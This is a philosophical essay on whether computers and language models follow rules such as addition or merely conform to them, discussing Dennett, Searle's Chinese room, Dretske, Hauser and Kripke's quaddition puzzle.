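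Dennett added a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband says he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical events, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision. The Earthling knows nothing about that junction, so the successful prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

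A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could calculate the Earthling's behaviour too, and so would expect the Earthling's prediction. Dennett agreed that the words would appear in the Martian's results one after another, as if on a Ouija board. But the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true sentence about them, because predicting that someone will utter certain words doesn't explain why the words are true.

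The story shows that a particle-by-particle account can leave something out, but it does not show that the omission involves belief or reason. A Martian who could only trace particles would be just as baffled by a cook who sees an ice cube in hot tea and predicts that it will melt. The Martian lacks the concept of temperature, but that does not mean the ice cube has beliefs. Dennett therefore needs a case in which the only workable description involves meaning or truth.

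### The two black boxes

*Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) describes a thought experiment in which a wire connects two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* makes the green light flash. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a string of 10,000 ones and zeros, never the same string twice. When they change a digit or two, the amber light nearly always flashes. They open the boxes and find an ordinary computer in each. They can trace every step from a given string to its light, but they cannot tell by examining a new string which light it will turn on.

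Then the two programmers, Al and Bo, explain their toy. Each had spent years compiling a database of truths about the world, with a program that draws further conclusions from them. Button *a* makes Al's computer select a statement that its database implies is true and send it as an English sentence in a standard character code. Button *b* makes it send a falsehood. Bo's computer translates the sentence into a different internal language and checks it against its own database. It flashes red for a truth, green for a falsehood and amber for anything other than a well-formed English sentence. With this explanation, anyone can compose a string that makes the red light flash, for example by encoding "Whales don't fly".

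The fit is not perfect. About one press in a billion produces the wrong colour, some supposed facts in the databases have turned out to be false, and some English truths are too long to send. Philosophers in the fable therefore object that being red is not the same as being true. On a more careful definition, a red string is a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes", where nearly everything box B "believes" is true. Some philosophers find exceptions to this as well. Al and Bo justify rounding up by replying that nobody has a better description and that this one has solved the mystery.

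In a postscript, Dennett granted that it must be possible to describe the red strings by their digits alone, since both boxes respond only to the form of signals. But he thought such a description would be hopelessly obscure. Without the concept of truth, nobody could specify the red strings compactly or produce new ones.

That seems right about the boxes, but correct sums do have a short description in terms of shapes, which schoolchildren learn as column addition. A scientist who had never heard of numbers could discover the table of digit pairs and the instruction for carrying, and then predict a calculator's every output. So the fable supports the argument only weakly for a device that takes in only digits. It supports the argument more strongly for a language model that can do sums in many formats, because no short list of shapes covers them all, and most strongly for inference on everyday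 subjects, where what follows from a sentence depends on what it means.

### Crystal, chaos and gadget

A machine's output may match a rule even if the machine doesn't contain the exact rule and the match isn't luck. Dennett's 1988 essay *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar assumption about the mind that also left out a third possibility. At a 1978 debate at Tufts University, Chomsky and Fodor attacked the work of Roger Schank, whose programs were meant to understand ordinary language by drawing on a large and untidy store of everyday knowledge. They began by calling the project a mistake in principle. By the end, Chomsky had conceded that thinking might really depend on hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices, but he said that psychology would then not be interesting. He saw two interesting possibilities. Psychology might resemble physics, with a few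 deep laws, or it might have no laws at all, in which case he would rather read Jane Austen. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, replied that there was a third possibility, that psychology might turn out to be like engineering.

Dennett called these three possibilities the mind as crystal, as chaos and as gadget, and he favoured the gadget. A gadget's parts have functions that people can analyse, but its design mixes elegant solutions with shortcuts and makeshift repairs. He argued that natural selection works like a tinkerer, so biologists find such mixtures everywhere. He contrasted this view with that of AI researchers he called logicists, who hoped to store all of a machine's knowledge as statements in one logical language. As such a machine approached a cliff, it would look up facts about gravity, impact and damage, and deduce that it should brake.

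A gadget could also explain why the adding machine is usually right. Suppose it contains a complete table of totals for pairs of digits, but only a rough way to estimate whether a column needs a carry. The machine would usually print the right total, and neither luck nor the full rule of addition would be the reason. This fits Dennett's view that a machine can show a reliable pattern without containing an exact copy of it. One objection is that once someone has listed the gadget's parts and how they work, it is unclear what the claim that the machine adds still explains.

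### Explaining the success from the design

An engineer who found the table and the rough carrying method would be taking the design stance, and could explain both why the machine is usually right and why its errors cluster at column totals of 9 and 10. The description "it adds but sometimes slips" accounts for the successes but does not by itself predict where the errors will fall. The engineer can explain the machine's success as more than a coincidence without crediting the machine with the rule of addition.

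Dennett's writings contain two answers. The first is that describing a single machine's parts misses what that machine has in common with others that work differently. In Dennett's comparison with spark plugs, people do not understand an engine until they realise that different devices could screw into the same socket and do the same job. Saying that a machine adds likewise identifies its job. The second answer is that a description of the design takes more calculation to use and, as Dennett noted in "Real Patterns", applies to fewer systems.

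Both points are good reasons to keep saying that machines add. But neither shows that the match would be a coincidence if we refused to say so, because the engineer's explanation would still be available. The engineer has to mention addition to show that the table and the carrying method usually produce the correct total, but only as the standard for judging the outputs, as the ellipse is for a planet's path.

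Dennett came close to conceding the point when he asked why the intentional stance works. For a thermostat, one answer is that engineers designed it well. He called this true but not very informative, because an informative answer would describe the features of the machinery that produce the performance.

### Giving the credit to the designer

Another reply accepts that the correctness needs explaining in terms of logic or arithmetic, but attributes the understanding to whoever built the machine. Kuczynski's device prints valid conclusions because engineers who understood validity designed it to, just as a music box plays in tune because its maker put the pins in the right places. Some philosophers in Dennett's fable say that Al and Bo were, in an important sense, in the boxes all along, because the two built the databases as models of their own beliefs. Others say that the strings have only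 "as if" semantic properties, and that red and green are really very complicated patterns of digits.

Al and Bo reply by asking what the critics would have said if the scientists had found the two of them inside the boxes, reading the messages and working the lights by hand. The critics would presumably have agreed that the red light responded to what Bo believed to be true. But Bo's brain also responds only to the physical form of signals, so some equally obscure pattern of digits would describe the strings that make him turn on the red light. If such a description means that the box does not really respond to truth, then Bo does not either. Pointing out that the box owes its reliability to a designer does not help the critics, since on Dennett's view people owe theirs to evolution.

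This argument works against critics who rely only on the existence of a formal description or a designer, but there could still be some other difference between Bo and the box. Some critics grant that a machine behaves exactly as if it understood but deny that it understands, on the ground that it lacks some further ingredient such as consciousness. Haugeland called this the "hollow shell" strategy and compared it to insisting that no drink made from coal tar could be wine, whatever it tasted like. John Searle's objection to computer understanding is an example.

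The designer reply is harder to defend for new cases. The maker of a music box chose every note, so those choices explain the whole tune. But there are about 10⁸⁰ pairs of forty-digit numbers, and no designer has worked out more than a tiny fraction of their totals. If a machine correctly adds a pair its designer never considered, the designer's knowledge can explain the result only through something now in the machine. Similarly, a teacher's instruction explains how a pupil learned to add, but the pupil does the sum. The reply therefore explains where the machine's ability came from but leaves open whether that ability consists in following a rule.

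### Whether a useful description is a true one

Someone could accept that "it adds" is the best short explanation of the outputs and still deny that it is literally true. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use when they treat the Earth and the Moon as if the mass of each were concentrated at one point, as they often do. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that this description is strictly false, though useful for many calculations. Fred Dretske, another philosopher, objected that centres of gravity are real. Dennett took a position between them, arguing that a centre of gravity is an abstraction but deserves to count as real because it helps to represent real forces. He contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but doesn't help to represent anything.

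He also argued that the accuracy of a description can explain its success. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows the local depths and hazards accurately. Astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. Descriptions in terms of meaning do support successful predictions, and Dennett thought they could also identify causes. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning is a better guide to the size of the crowd than the style of its lettering.

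These examples make it hard to dismiss "it adds" as a mere manner of speaking, so the description must get something right about the machine. Dennett expected something in the brain to match, at least loosely, the pattern in people's behaviour, but he insisted that one could doubt this without doubting the pattern. By the same reasoning, the success of "it adds" confirms a pattern in the machine's outputs but leaves open whether anything inside the machine corresponds to the rule.

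The argument is sufficient for a philosopher who thinks that the outward pattern is all there is to adding. Hauser takes a similar view in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, holding that pocket calculators do think, in an unexciting sense of the word. A philosopher who thinks that a system follows a rule only if the rule is among the causes of its behaviour will find the argument incomplete, and Dennett can answer that objection only by assuming his own account of belief.

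### When nobody wrote the rule in

The formal solution to the puzzle of mechanical reason assumes that somebody chose the machine's rules and could prove that those rules preserve truth, but developers who train a neural network do neither.

This makes it harder to credit a designer, because the developers know the rule of addition but do not put it into the weights. Some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the training text, whose sums were mostly right because they could add. If the model has seen a particular sum many times, this may be the whole explanation, as when a child recites that seven fives are thirty-five. If the sum is new, the model needs a method that carries over from the old examples, and more than one method fits them. It could be the ordinary carrying procedure or a mechanism that combines a partial procedure with estimates and memorised fragments.

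It explains little to say that training favoured right answers, because that would be equally true of a network that had learned only shortcuts. The claim resembles Dennett's remark that evolution designed people to be rational, which he considered true but "strikingly uninformative".

A trained network also comes without a design that anyone can read. Until researchers work one out, the intentional stance may be the only practical way to predict what the network will do. By Dennett's own standards, that is a poor reason to say that the network adds or infers. He thought it intolerable that a thing should be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. Likewise, whether a network follows a rule cannot depend on whether anyone understands its design. Researchers may also come to understand that design, since they can inspect and alter every weight and have already identified circuits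 that perform some of the computation in trained networks.

The mistakes of a trained system need explaining as much as its successes. If the adding machine follows the rule and slips at a constant rate on borderline carries, its mistakes should be spread across all numbers that involve such carries. In the two-gambler version of the example, half of the machine's mistakes on short sums occurred when the first number was 37. One bad part in a gadget would explain that pattern, but a constant rate of slipping would not.

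## Searle's objection that computers only act as if they follow rules

The American philosopher John Searle held that a computer follows no rules even when it makes no mistakes, so which mistakes it makes would not have mattered to him. He accepted that people find it useful to speak of machines adding or obeying instructions, but he thought they were speaking metaphorically, like a gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty.

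### Acting because of what a rule means

Searle (1986) argued that computers only act as if they follow rules in *Minds, Brains and Science* (chapter 3, pp. 46–48), a book based on his 1984 BBC radio lectures. Whenever he visited Britain, he had to remind himself to drive on the left. He argued that he was following this rule because its meaning helped to cause what he did. Other rules describe the same driving equally well. For example, British cars have the steering wheel on the right, so a driver who keeps left on a two-lane road also keeps the wheel nearest the centre line, but Searle was not following a rule about steering wheels.

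Searle also compared his own parking with the method his children learned at driving school. The school taught them to approach the kerb with the steering wheel turned fully to the right until their front wheels were level with the rear wheels of the car in front, and then to turn the steering wheel fully to the left. Searle just looked at the kerb and tried to get close without hitting anything. An onlooker might see identical movements, but only the children would be following the school's rule.

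Searle's view is close to Quine's distinction between a rule that fits behaviour and a rule that guides it, but Searle also requires the rule to guide behaviour through its meaning. A program determines how each state of a computer leads to the next, but on Searle's account nothing in the machine responds to what the instructions mean. He concluded that computers "only act in accord with certain formal procedures". The same can be said of the solar system, and he saw no harm in saying that either one follows rules, as long as nobody took it literally.

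A simple test would show which rule a driver in Britain is following. In a French car, with the wheel on the left, a driver guided by "keep left" would stay on the left, while one guided by the rule about the wheel would cross to the right. But engineers could give a self-driving car either disposition. The computer scientist William Rapaport made a similar point about the book in *To Think or Not to Think* (1988). He replied that a computer may run one of two rules that give the same outputs, and may also store information about which rule it is running and what the rule is for. He added that it can even have false beliefs about what causes its behaviour, as people do. So the difference between two equivalent rules does not separate people from computers. Searle could answer that the stored information is only more symbols, which mean nothing to the machine either.

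He also thought that people follow fewer rules than cognitive scientists suppose. People cannot see ultraviolet light because their eyes are not sensitive to it, not because they follow a rule against seeing it. Walkers stay upright largely because of fluid in the inner ear, which doesn't calculate anything. Searle suspected that much of what the brain does is like this. Chomsky had inferred from features that all languages share that the brain contains a set of unconscious rules. Searle therefore rejected that inference, although he granted that rules of language and of games do seem to play a crucial part in behaviour. By his standard, reliable and intelligent behaviour is weak evidence of rule-following in people as well as in machines.

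### Three kinds of intentionality

Searle's demand depends on a view about where meaning comes from. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he used three remarks about thirst to distinguish three ways of talking about intentionality, the property of being about something. A person who says "I am thirsty" reports a desire for water. This desire has intrinsic intentionality because it is about drinking whether or not anyone interprets it. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. "My lawn is thirsty" ascribes only as-if intentionality, since the lawn needs water but has no states that are about anything.

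The numerals on a calculator's display have derived intentionality because its users take "6" to stand for six. If they say that the calculator knows how to add, they are speaking figuratively, as they would be if they called a lawn thirsty. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Searle said that a calculator adding 6 and 3 does not know that "6" stands for the number six.

Searle thought that anyone who rejected the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality would have to attribute minds to everything. Everything in nature behaves with some regularity, so one can describe anything as if it were obeying a rule. Without the distinction, water running downhill would really be processing information about the slope. This is a good argument against inferring that a system follows a rule merely because it conforms to one. It does not refute Dennett, whose intentional stance already excludes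 objects such as lecterns.

### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument concerns language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he directed it at Roger Schank's programs, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers can infer that he did not eat it, and Schank's programs could give the same answer. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

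Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules and his skill at applying them become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers by understanding them. Searle concluded that a computer running these rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks in the Chinese case, and so would not understand the stories either.

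The man in the room follows the English instructions because he reads them, understands them and acts on what they mean. His output also matches the rules of Chinese grammar, but he only conforms to those rules, since he might not even recognise the symbols as Chinese. If a computer replaces him, the instructions become settings of its circuits, and nobody in the room reads them. By Searle's standard, the computer conforms to both the instructions and Chinese grammar but follows neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the man as following instructions, but puts "follows" in quotation marks when describing the computer.

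The encyclopedia traces the idea to the "paper machine" that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1948, a chess program he had written to be carried out by hand by a person who did not need to know how to play chess. She would follow Turing's instructions without following the rule that bishops move diagonally.

Suppose a clerk receives an addition table and the carrying instruction for column addition, but with unfamiliar shapes in place of the numerals, and nobody tells her that the shapes stand for numbers. She gets every total right. In Searle's terms, she follows a rule about shapes and only conforms to the rule of addition. A machine with the same table built into it does not follow even the rule about shapes.

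Many of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Some critics suggested that the man would then have a second subsystem in him that did understand it. Searle objected that their only reason for saying so was that the right symbols came out, and whether that is enough was the point in dispute. His own answer also makes a disputed assumption, that nothing inside a person could understand Chinese unless the person did.

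### Why better performance is no answer

The answers from the Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so Searle's argument does not depend on the answers containing errors. Searle said that he understood English fully, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. He said that his adding machine understood "exactly nothing", just as he understood no Chinese.

For Searle, a machine that gets 100% of sums right is no closer to following the rule than one that gets 98% right, so high accuracy is no reason to count approximating a rule as following it.

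People who follow a rule still make mistakes, so accuracy is not necessary for following one. Nor is it sufficient, so no future improvement in machines' accuracy would answer the objection. But the objection also cannot be used to distinguish a network that has memorised thousands of sums from one that has learned a general method, since neither would understand what it was doing.

### Whether computation is in the physics

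In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepted that a computer manipulates symbols. He withdrew that concession in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association that he reworked as the ninth chapter of *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but it has to produce certain physical effects, whereas a computer can be made of almost anything, including water pipes or trained pigeons, provided that someone can treat its states as zeros and ones. Searle inferred that being a zero, unlike having a certain mass, is not a physical property. Nature might contain objects shaped like chairs, but none of them would function as a chair until someone used it as one. Preston observes that this argument concedes less to the computational view of the mind than the Chinese room does.

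Searle concluded that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because its molecules were moving in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure. He granted that a stricter definition of computation would probably exclude walls, for example by requiring the right causal relations among a program's states. But he thought the main difficulty would remain, because somebody would still have to interpret the states as symbols.

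He then contrasted a person who does long division with a machine programmed to do it the same way. The person consciously goes through the steps, which explains the answer, whereas the machine "is not literally following any rules at all". Searle himself raised the difficulty that people explain what computers do by citing their programs. For example, they say that a key has a certain effect because the machine is running the text editor vi and not emacs. He replied that such explanations refer indirectly to what the programmer intended, and compared them to explaining that a book begins with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. He could give the same reply to those who argue that a machine's success is unexplained unless it follows the rule.

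This reply seems weak. Pressing the key has different physical effects depending on which editor is running, and it would still have them if everyone who knew about editors had died. The pattern of causes doesn't depend on an observer, though the label "zero" may. Searle allowed that scientists might discover a pattern in the brain that matched a program, but he denied that having the pattern is enough to be computing.

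John McCarthy (1986) had already argued, in a letter to Dennett, that there are few machines whose behaviour observers can interpret in two quite different ways. He compared interpreting a machine to breaking a code. A chemistry book could in principle also be a novel in some other language, but he thought this about as likely as a philosopher suffocating because all the air in the room had moved away from his nose.

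The information theorist Claude Shannon had shown why. In the simplest ciphers, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair them up, so it takes about 88 bits to specify one. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because much of the text is predictable. Each letter of the coded message therefore provides about 3.2 of the 88 bits needed to identify the pairing, and after some 28 letters usually only one sensible reading is left. When more than one remains, the differences tend to be small. McCarthy gave the sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" and challenged Dennett to find its other solution. Since *m* occurs only once and *f* not at all, "mort" (dead) could equally be "fort" (strong).

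McCarthy expected that any reasonably elaborate robot would allow only one interpretation. His argument works well against Searle's example of a wall that can be interpreted as running WordStar, because the key for translating the wall's molecular movements into the program's steps would have to be about as long as the list of steps. It is less effective against Searle's main claim, because a robot's only possible interpretation could still mean nothing to the robot, just as a coded message with only one solution means nothing to the paper it is written on.

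### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett's most direct reply was that people have no intrinsic intentionality either. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) recalled suggesting to Jerry Fodor, whom he had taken for an ally, that they discuss a very simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a worthless slug as a coin. Fodor retorted that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts.

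Dennett called his machine a "two-bitser", after the American slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, it goes into a physical state he called Q and releases a drink. Some slugs also put it into state Q, and these cases are mistakes only because its designers and owners want it to detect quarters. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines could not tell them apart. If a Panamanian drinks company has chosen the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, accepting its first coin there would be neither correct nor a mistake.

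Searle and Fodor could agree with all this, since they thought talk of a machine's mistakes was only a manner of speaking. They disagreed with Dennett when he applied the same principles to people. He imagined that someone takes a man called Jones to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and Jones sees one. Dennett's opponents held that there must be a fact about whether Jones wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about Jones than about the two-bitser.

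To make this easier to accept, Dennett described someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their hibernation capsule until 2401. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and choose between actions that its builder could not foresee, yet all its goals derive from the builder's wish to survive. Dennett argued that people are in the same position, because natural selection built them, in effect, as survival machines for their genes. Human intentionality would then derive from genes, which have only the as-if kind.

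One can object that "derived" has changed its meaning. French speakers give a sentence its meaning by using it to say something, but genes do not use anyone's thoughts to say anything. Natural selection explains only how creatures with thoughts came to exist. A thought could have an evolutionary history and still be about horses in its own right. This seems a fair objection to the step from robots to people, but it does not explain how a thought comes to be about horses. If Dennett is right that history and use are all there is to find, then people, like computers, lack the kind of meaning that Searle thought guided people, and his contrast between the two disappears.

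### Speed and consciousness

Searle held that no program could by itself produce states that are about anything. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, suggested that many people accept this conclusion because they confuse it with a more modest claim, that no electronic computer could control behaviour as quick and intelligent as a person's. Dennett thought the modest claim might be true, simply because computers might be too slow, but he was not convinced. If two machines ran the same program, but one was a million times slower because it was made of beer cans tied together with string, only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett was willing to say that only the fast one had a mind.

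The man in the Chinese room is an extremely slow computer. A language model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions to produce each short piece of text. At one step a second, the man would need more than six thousand years to produce one piece. This is hard to picture, which may partly explain the feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But speed has little to do with whether someone follows a rule, since a clerk who takes a week to do a sum can follow the rule of addition as faithfully as one who takes a minute.

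Searle also conceded that silicon chips might match everything a brain does, at full speed, but insisted that even this would not show that they understood. Dennett took this to mean that Searle was really concerned with consciousness. He complained that no outside observation could settle which brains had the crucial power, so for all we could tell, left-handed people might lack it. Dennett also rejected Searle's premise that symbol manipulation is not enough for meaning. In his view, the right program running on a fast enough machine is sufficient for derived intentionality, which is the only kind that exists.

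*The Rediscovery of the Mind* made the link with consciousness explicit through what Searle called the connection principle, which holds that a state of the brain can be about something only if its content could in principle become conscious. A memory of one's childhood home passes this test even when one is not thinking of it, because one can call it to mind. The rules of grammar that Chomsky attributes to speakers do not pass if speakers can never become aware of them. The principle therefore excludes much of the supposed rule-following in people as well as in machines.

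Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, pointed out what this would mean for the study of simple animals. Searle regarded consciousness as an on/off matter and did not know whether crabs or snails had it. Suppose that biologists find one state in a spider's nervous system that seems to represent where a fly is in the web, and another that seems to represent the best route to it. On Searle's view, this description may be literally true if spiders are conscious, but otherwise it is only a metaphor. Added complexity could not gradually make it literally true, which leaves no room for Dennett's "sorta". Searle also denied that hearts have functions except relative to people's interests. Dennett took this to imply that an aeroplane's wings are really for flying but an eagle's are not. These consequences are hard to accept, though they do not prove Searle wrong.

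### Whether a pocket calculator adds

Fred Dretske denied in 1985 that a pocket calculator adds, even though it gets everyday sums right every time. He warned that saying even that a machine adds would breach the barrier between mind and machine. His reason was different from Searle's. A person's word "dog" is connected with dogs because the sight or sound of one can prompt it. A computer may store the information that dogs are animals, but no dog has ever affected its symbol for them. Dretske concluded that a computer's symbols mean nothing to it.

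Hauser argued that his calculator, Cal, thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. Against Dretske, he pointed out that people blind from birth can talk meaningfully about colours, and that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear. Nobody has ever seen or heard the number two, either. If meaning two by "2" requires only an ability to count something, a machine that counts key presses would qualify. Against Searle, Hauser argued that if consciousness were the test of thinking, no one could know that anybody else was thinking. He added that for Cal to calculate, it is enough that a person could carry out the same procedure by hand and would be calculating in doing so. The clerk with the unfamiliar shapes makes this last point doubtful, because she carries out a correct procedure by hand, yet Searle would dispute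 that she is calculating.

In comments accompanying the essay, Rapaport denied that a mere pocket calculator can count key presses, but he thought there was a stronger case that Cal means numbers. Cal connects the numerals on its keys and display with internal states that serve as numbers, and it performs the right operations on them. He therefore agreed that Cal calculates. In his view, whether it also thinks depends on what "thinking" means. Hauser's conclusion is true but unexciting if thinking means having at least one mental ability, and false if it means having most of them. Cal cannot set its own problems, interpret its answers or connect its sums with counting things, but Rapaport believed that a suitably programmed computer could do all three.

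This makes the disagreement about "thinks" look largely verbal, but Rapaport's list is useful because we can test for the abilities on it. Language models can set themselves sums and explain the answers, so they come closer to meeting it than Cal does. Searle would again reply that the explanations are only more symbols.

### Switches, causes and what remains of the rule

The philosopher Vincent Müller reached Searle's conclusion by looking at how computers work. Haugeland had claimed that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we regard its processor as responding to what the instructions mean. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, replied that the processor doesn't need to understand anything, because the input and the current state of its switches physically cause the next state. He compared it to a vending machine that delivers a can when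 someone inserts coins and presses a button. One common arrangement of switches outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. An engineer can read this as the logical relation "one or the other but not both", or as the units digit in binary addition, where 1 plus 1 gives 0 and another switch carries the one. The switches work the same way under either reading.

Müller's argument shows that a computer can run a program without understanding any rule, but not that a purely causal system cannot follow one. Neurons also respond only to physical causes, yet people follow rules. Searle would agree, since he held that brain processes cause understanding. He also considered it an empirical question whether silicon chips could do the same. So if people follow rules and computers don't, the difference must be that people understand the rules, because both work through physical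 causes.

That part of the dispute is about meaning and consciousness, and it would be the same whether the program answered questions about hamburgers or added numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects Searle's view of how meaning and consciousness are linked could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. Evidence about how a machine carries digits when it adds will not settle these questions.

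Which procedure a machine uses is also a question about rules, and it does not depend on consciousness. Searle remarked that some calculators multiply seven by three through repeated addition. They have no further procedure for adding, because the hardware just does it. Another calculator might look up its products in a stored table. Both would print 21, and Searle would say that neither understands multiplication. But if the adding circuit failed, only the second calculator could still multiply. An engineer can find out which procedure a machine uses, even if everything Searle said about meaning is right.

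## Which rule an imperfect system is following

Anyone who says that a machine nearly adds has already chosen addition as the rule to judge it by. Jones and Brown, the two gamblers who bet on the adding machine, agree about everything it has printed so far. But half of the outputs that Jones counts as mistakes are correct by Brown's rule, which has an extra clause for sums that begin with 37. Describing the machine as an imperfect adder requires a reason to prefer Jones's rule. Saul Kripke argued in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein that no fact about a machine, or even about a person, provides such a reason.

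### 68 + 57

Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke called quaddition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Every sum she has done fits both functions. The sceptic says that if she wants to use "plus" as she used it before, she should answer 5.

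Kripke called this suggestion "absolutely wild", but he held that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The sceptic grants her complete knowledge of her own mind and past behaviour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument is that she still could not point to a fact that singles out addition, because no such fact exists. The sceptic is therefore asking whether she was following one rule rather than the other, not just how anyone could find out. If she meant neither function in the past, she also means neither now.

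She might reply that she learned a general method and not a list of sums. She lines up the digits, adds each column and carries. But she also learned the word "carry" from a limited number of examples, and the sceptic can say that by "carry" she meant something that matches carrying only when both numbers are below 57. An instruction for interpreting "carry" would raise the same question. Kripke considered several other candidates for what fixes her meaning, including a mental image, a distinctive feeling that goes with meaning "plus", and the grasp of an abstract object, and argued that they all fail.

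Kripke did not accept that words mean nothing, a conclusion he called "insane and intolerable". The solution he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf relied on agreement within a community. A more direct answer would have to identify the missing fact, and he set two conditions for it.

First, the fact must pick out the right function. It must make 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57 and determine the correct answer to every other sum, including those that nobody will ever attempt. Almost all philosophers accept this condition. Kripke also required the fact to show why the woman is justified in answering 125. A prediction that she will say 125 is not enough, because she might be tired and say 115 when she should have said 125. Philosophers disagree about this second condition. Some think that meaning something by a word places a person under an obligation, while others think it only sorts her answers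 into correct and incorrect.

Both conditions matter for machines. Calling an output a slip implies that another output was correct, which requires at least a fact that determines which function the machine is computing. Saying that the machine should have printed something else also requires explaining where that "should" comes from.

### Broken adders and working quadders

An adding machine does not answer the sceptic, even though it has no words to misinterpret and its gears or circuits seem to embody addition. Suppose the machine receives 68 and 57 and prints 5. Most people would call this a malfunction, but Kripke's response, as Feser (2012) summarises it in *Kripke contra computationalism*, is that whether an output is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running. If it is running a program for quaddition, 5 is correct and 125 would be the malfunction. We therefore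 cannot work out the program by setting the malfunctions aside, because identifying them requires knowing the program.

Real machines are also finite, while the table of sums is infinite. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error sign for 60,000,000 + 50,000,000. Its behaviour exactly matches a function that gives the total up to 99,999,999 and an error sign after that. People say that the calculator adds but has a small display, but no sum they typed in could rule out that it computes this other function perfectly. A larger display or more memory would only raise the limit.

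Inspecting the machine's parts is of limited help in identifying which rule it follows. An engineer may find a loose wire and say that it caused the 5. But the wire is faulty only if the design called for a connection there, and someone who wanted a quadder might have left it loose on purpose. The blueprint would settle the matter by showing what the designer intended, but that intention is not a fact about the machine's physics.

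Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, disagreed, arguing that the usual definition of computing a function, applied to physical machines, escapes Kripke's criticisms and is not circular. One could try to avoid circularity by defining undisturbed operation without mentioning sums, for example as voltage and temperature staying within certain limits, and then asking what the machine would print under those conditions. Philosophers have made similar proposals about people.

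### What the system would do in ideal conditions

On the dispositional view, a woman means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer with the sum. This rules out the original version of quaddition, since she would say 125 if asked for 68 + 57. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only in sums she could never do.

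The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A fragile glass on Earth would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, the woman's answer to an enormous sum is the one she would reach by repeating her usual procedure often enough. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be at Alpha Centauri without changing, while the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to do the sum. She could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with such a brain, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

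Blackburn's reply seems more convincing for computers. Engineers can often add memory to a computer without changing its program or processor, so it is reasonable to ask what that computer would do with more memory. But they have to decide which changes leave it the same machine. A calculator with a longer display might show the full total, or it might still show an error sign because its program sets the limit at eight digits.

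Mistakes are a harder problem than size for a simple dispositional theory. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so gives 28 for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. Brown and VanLehn would call this a bug, not a slip. But a teacher would still mark 28 wrong, and the theory cannot explain why.

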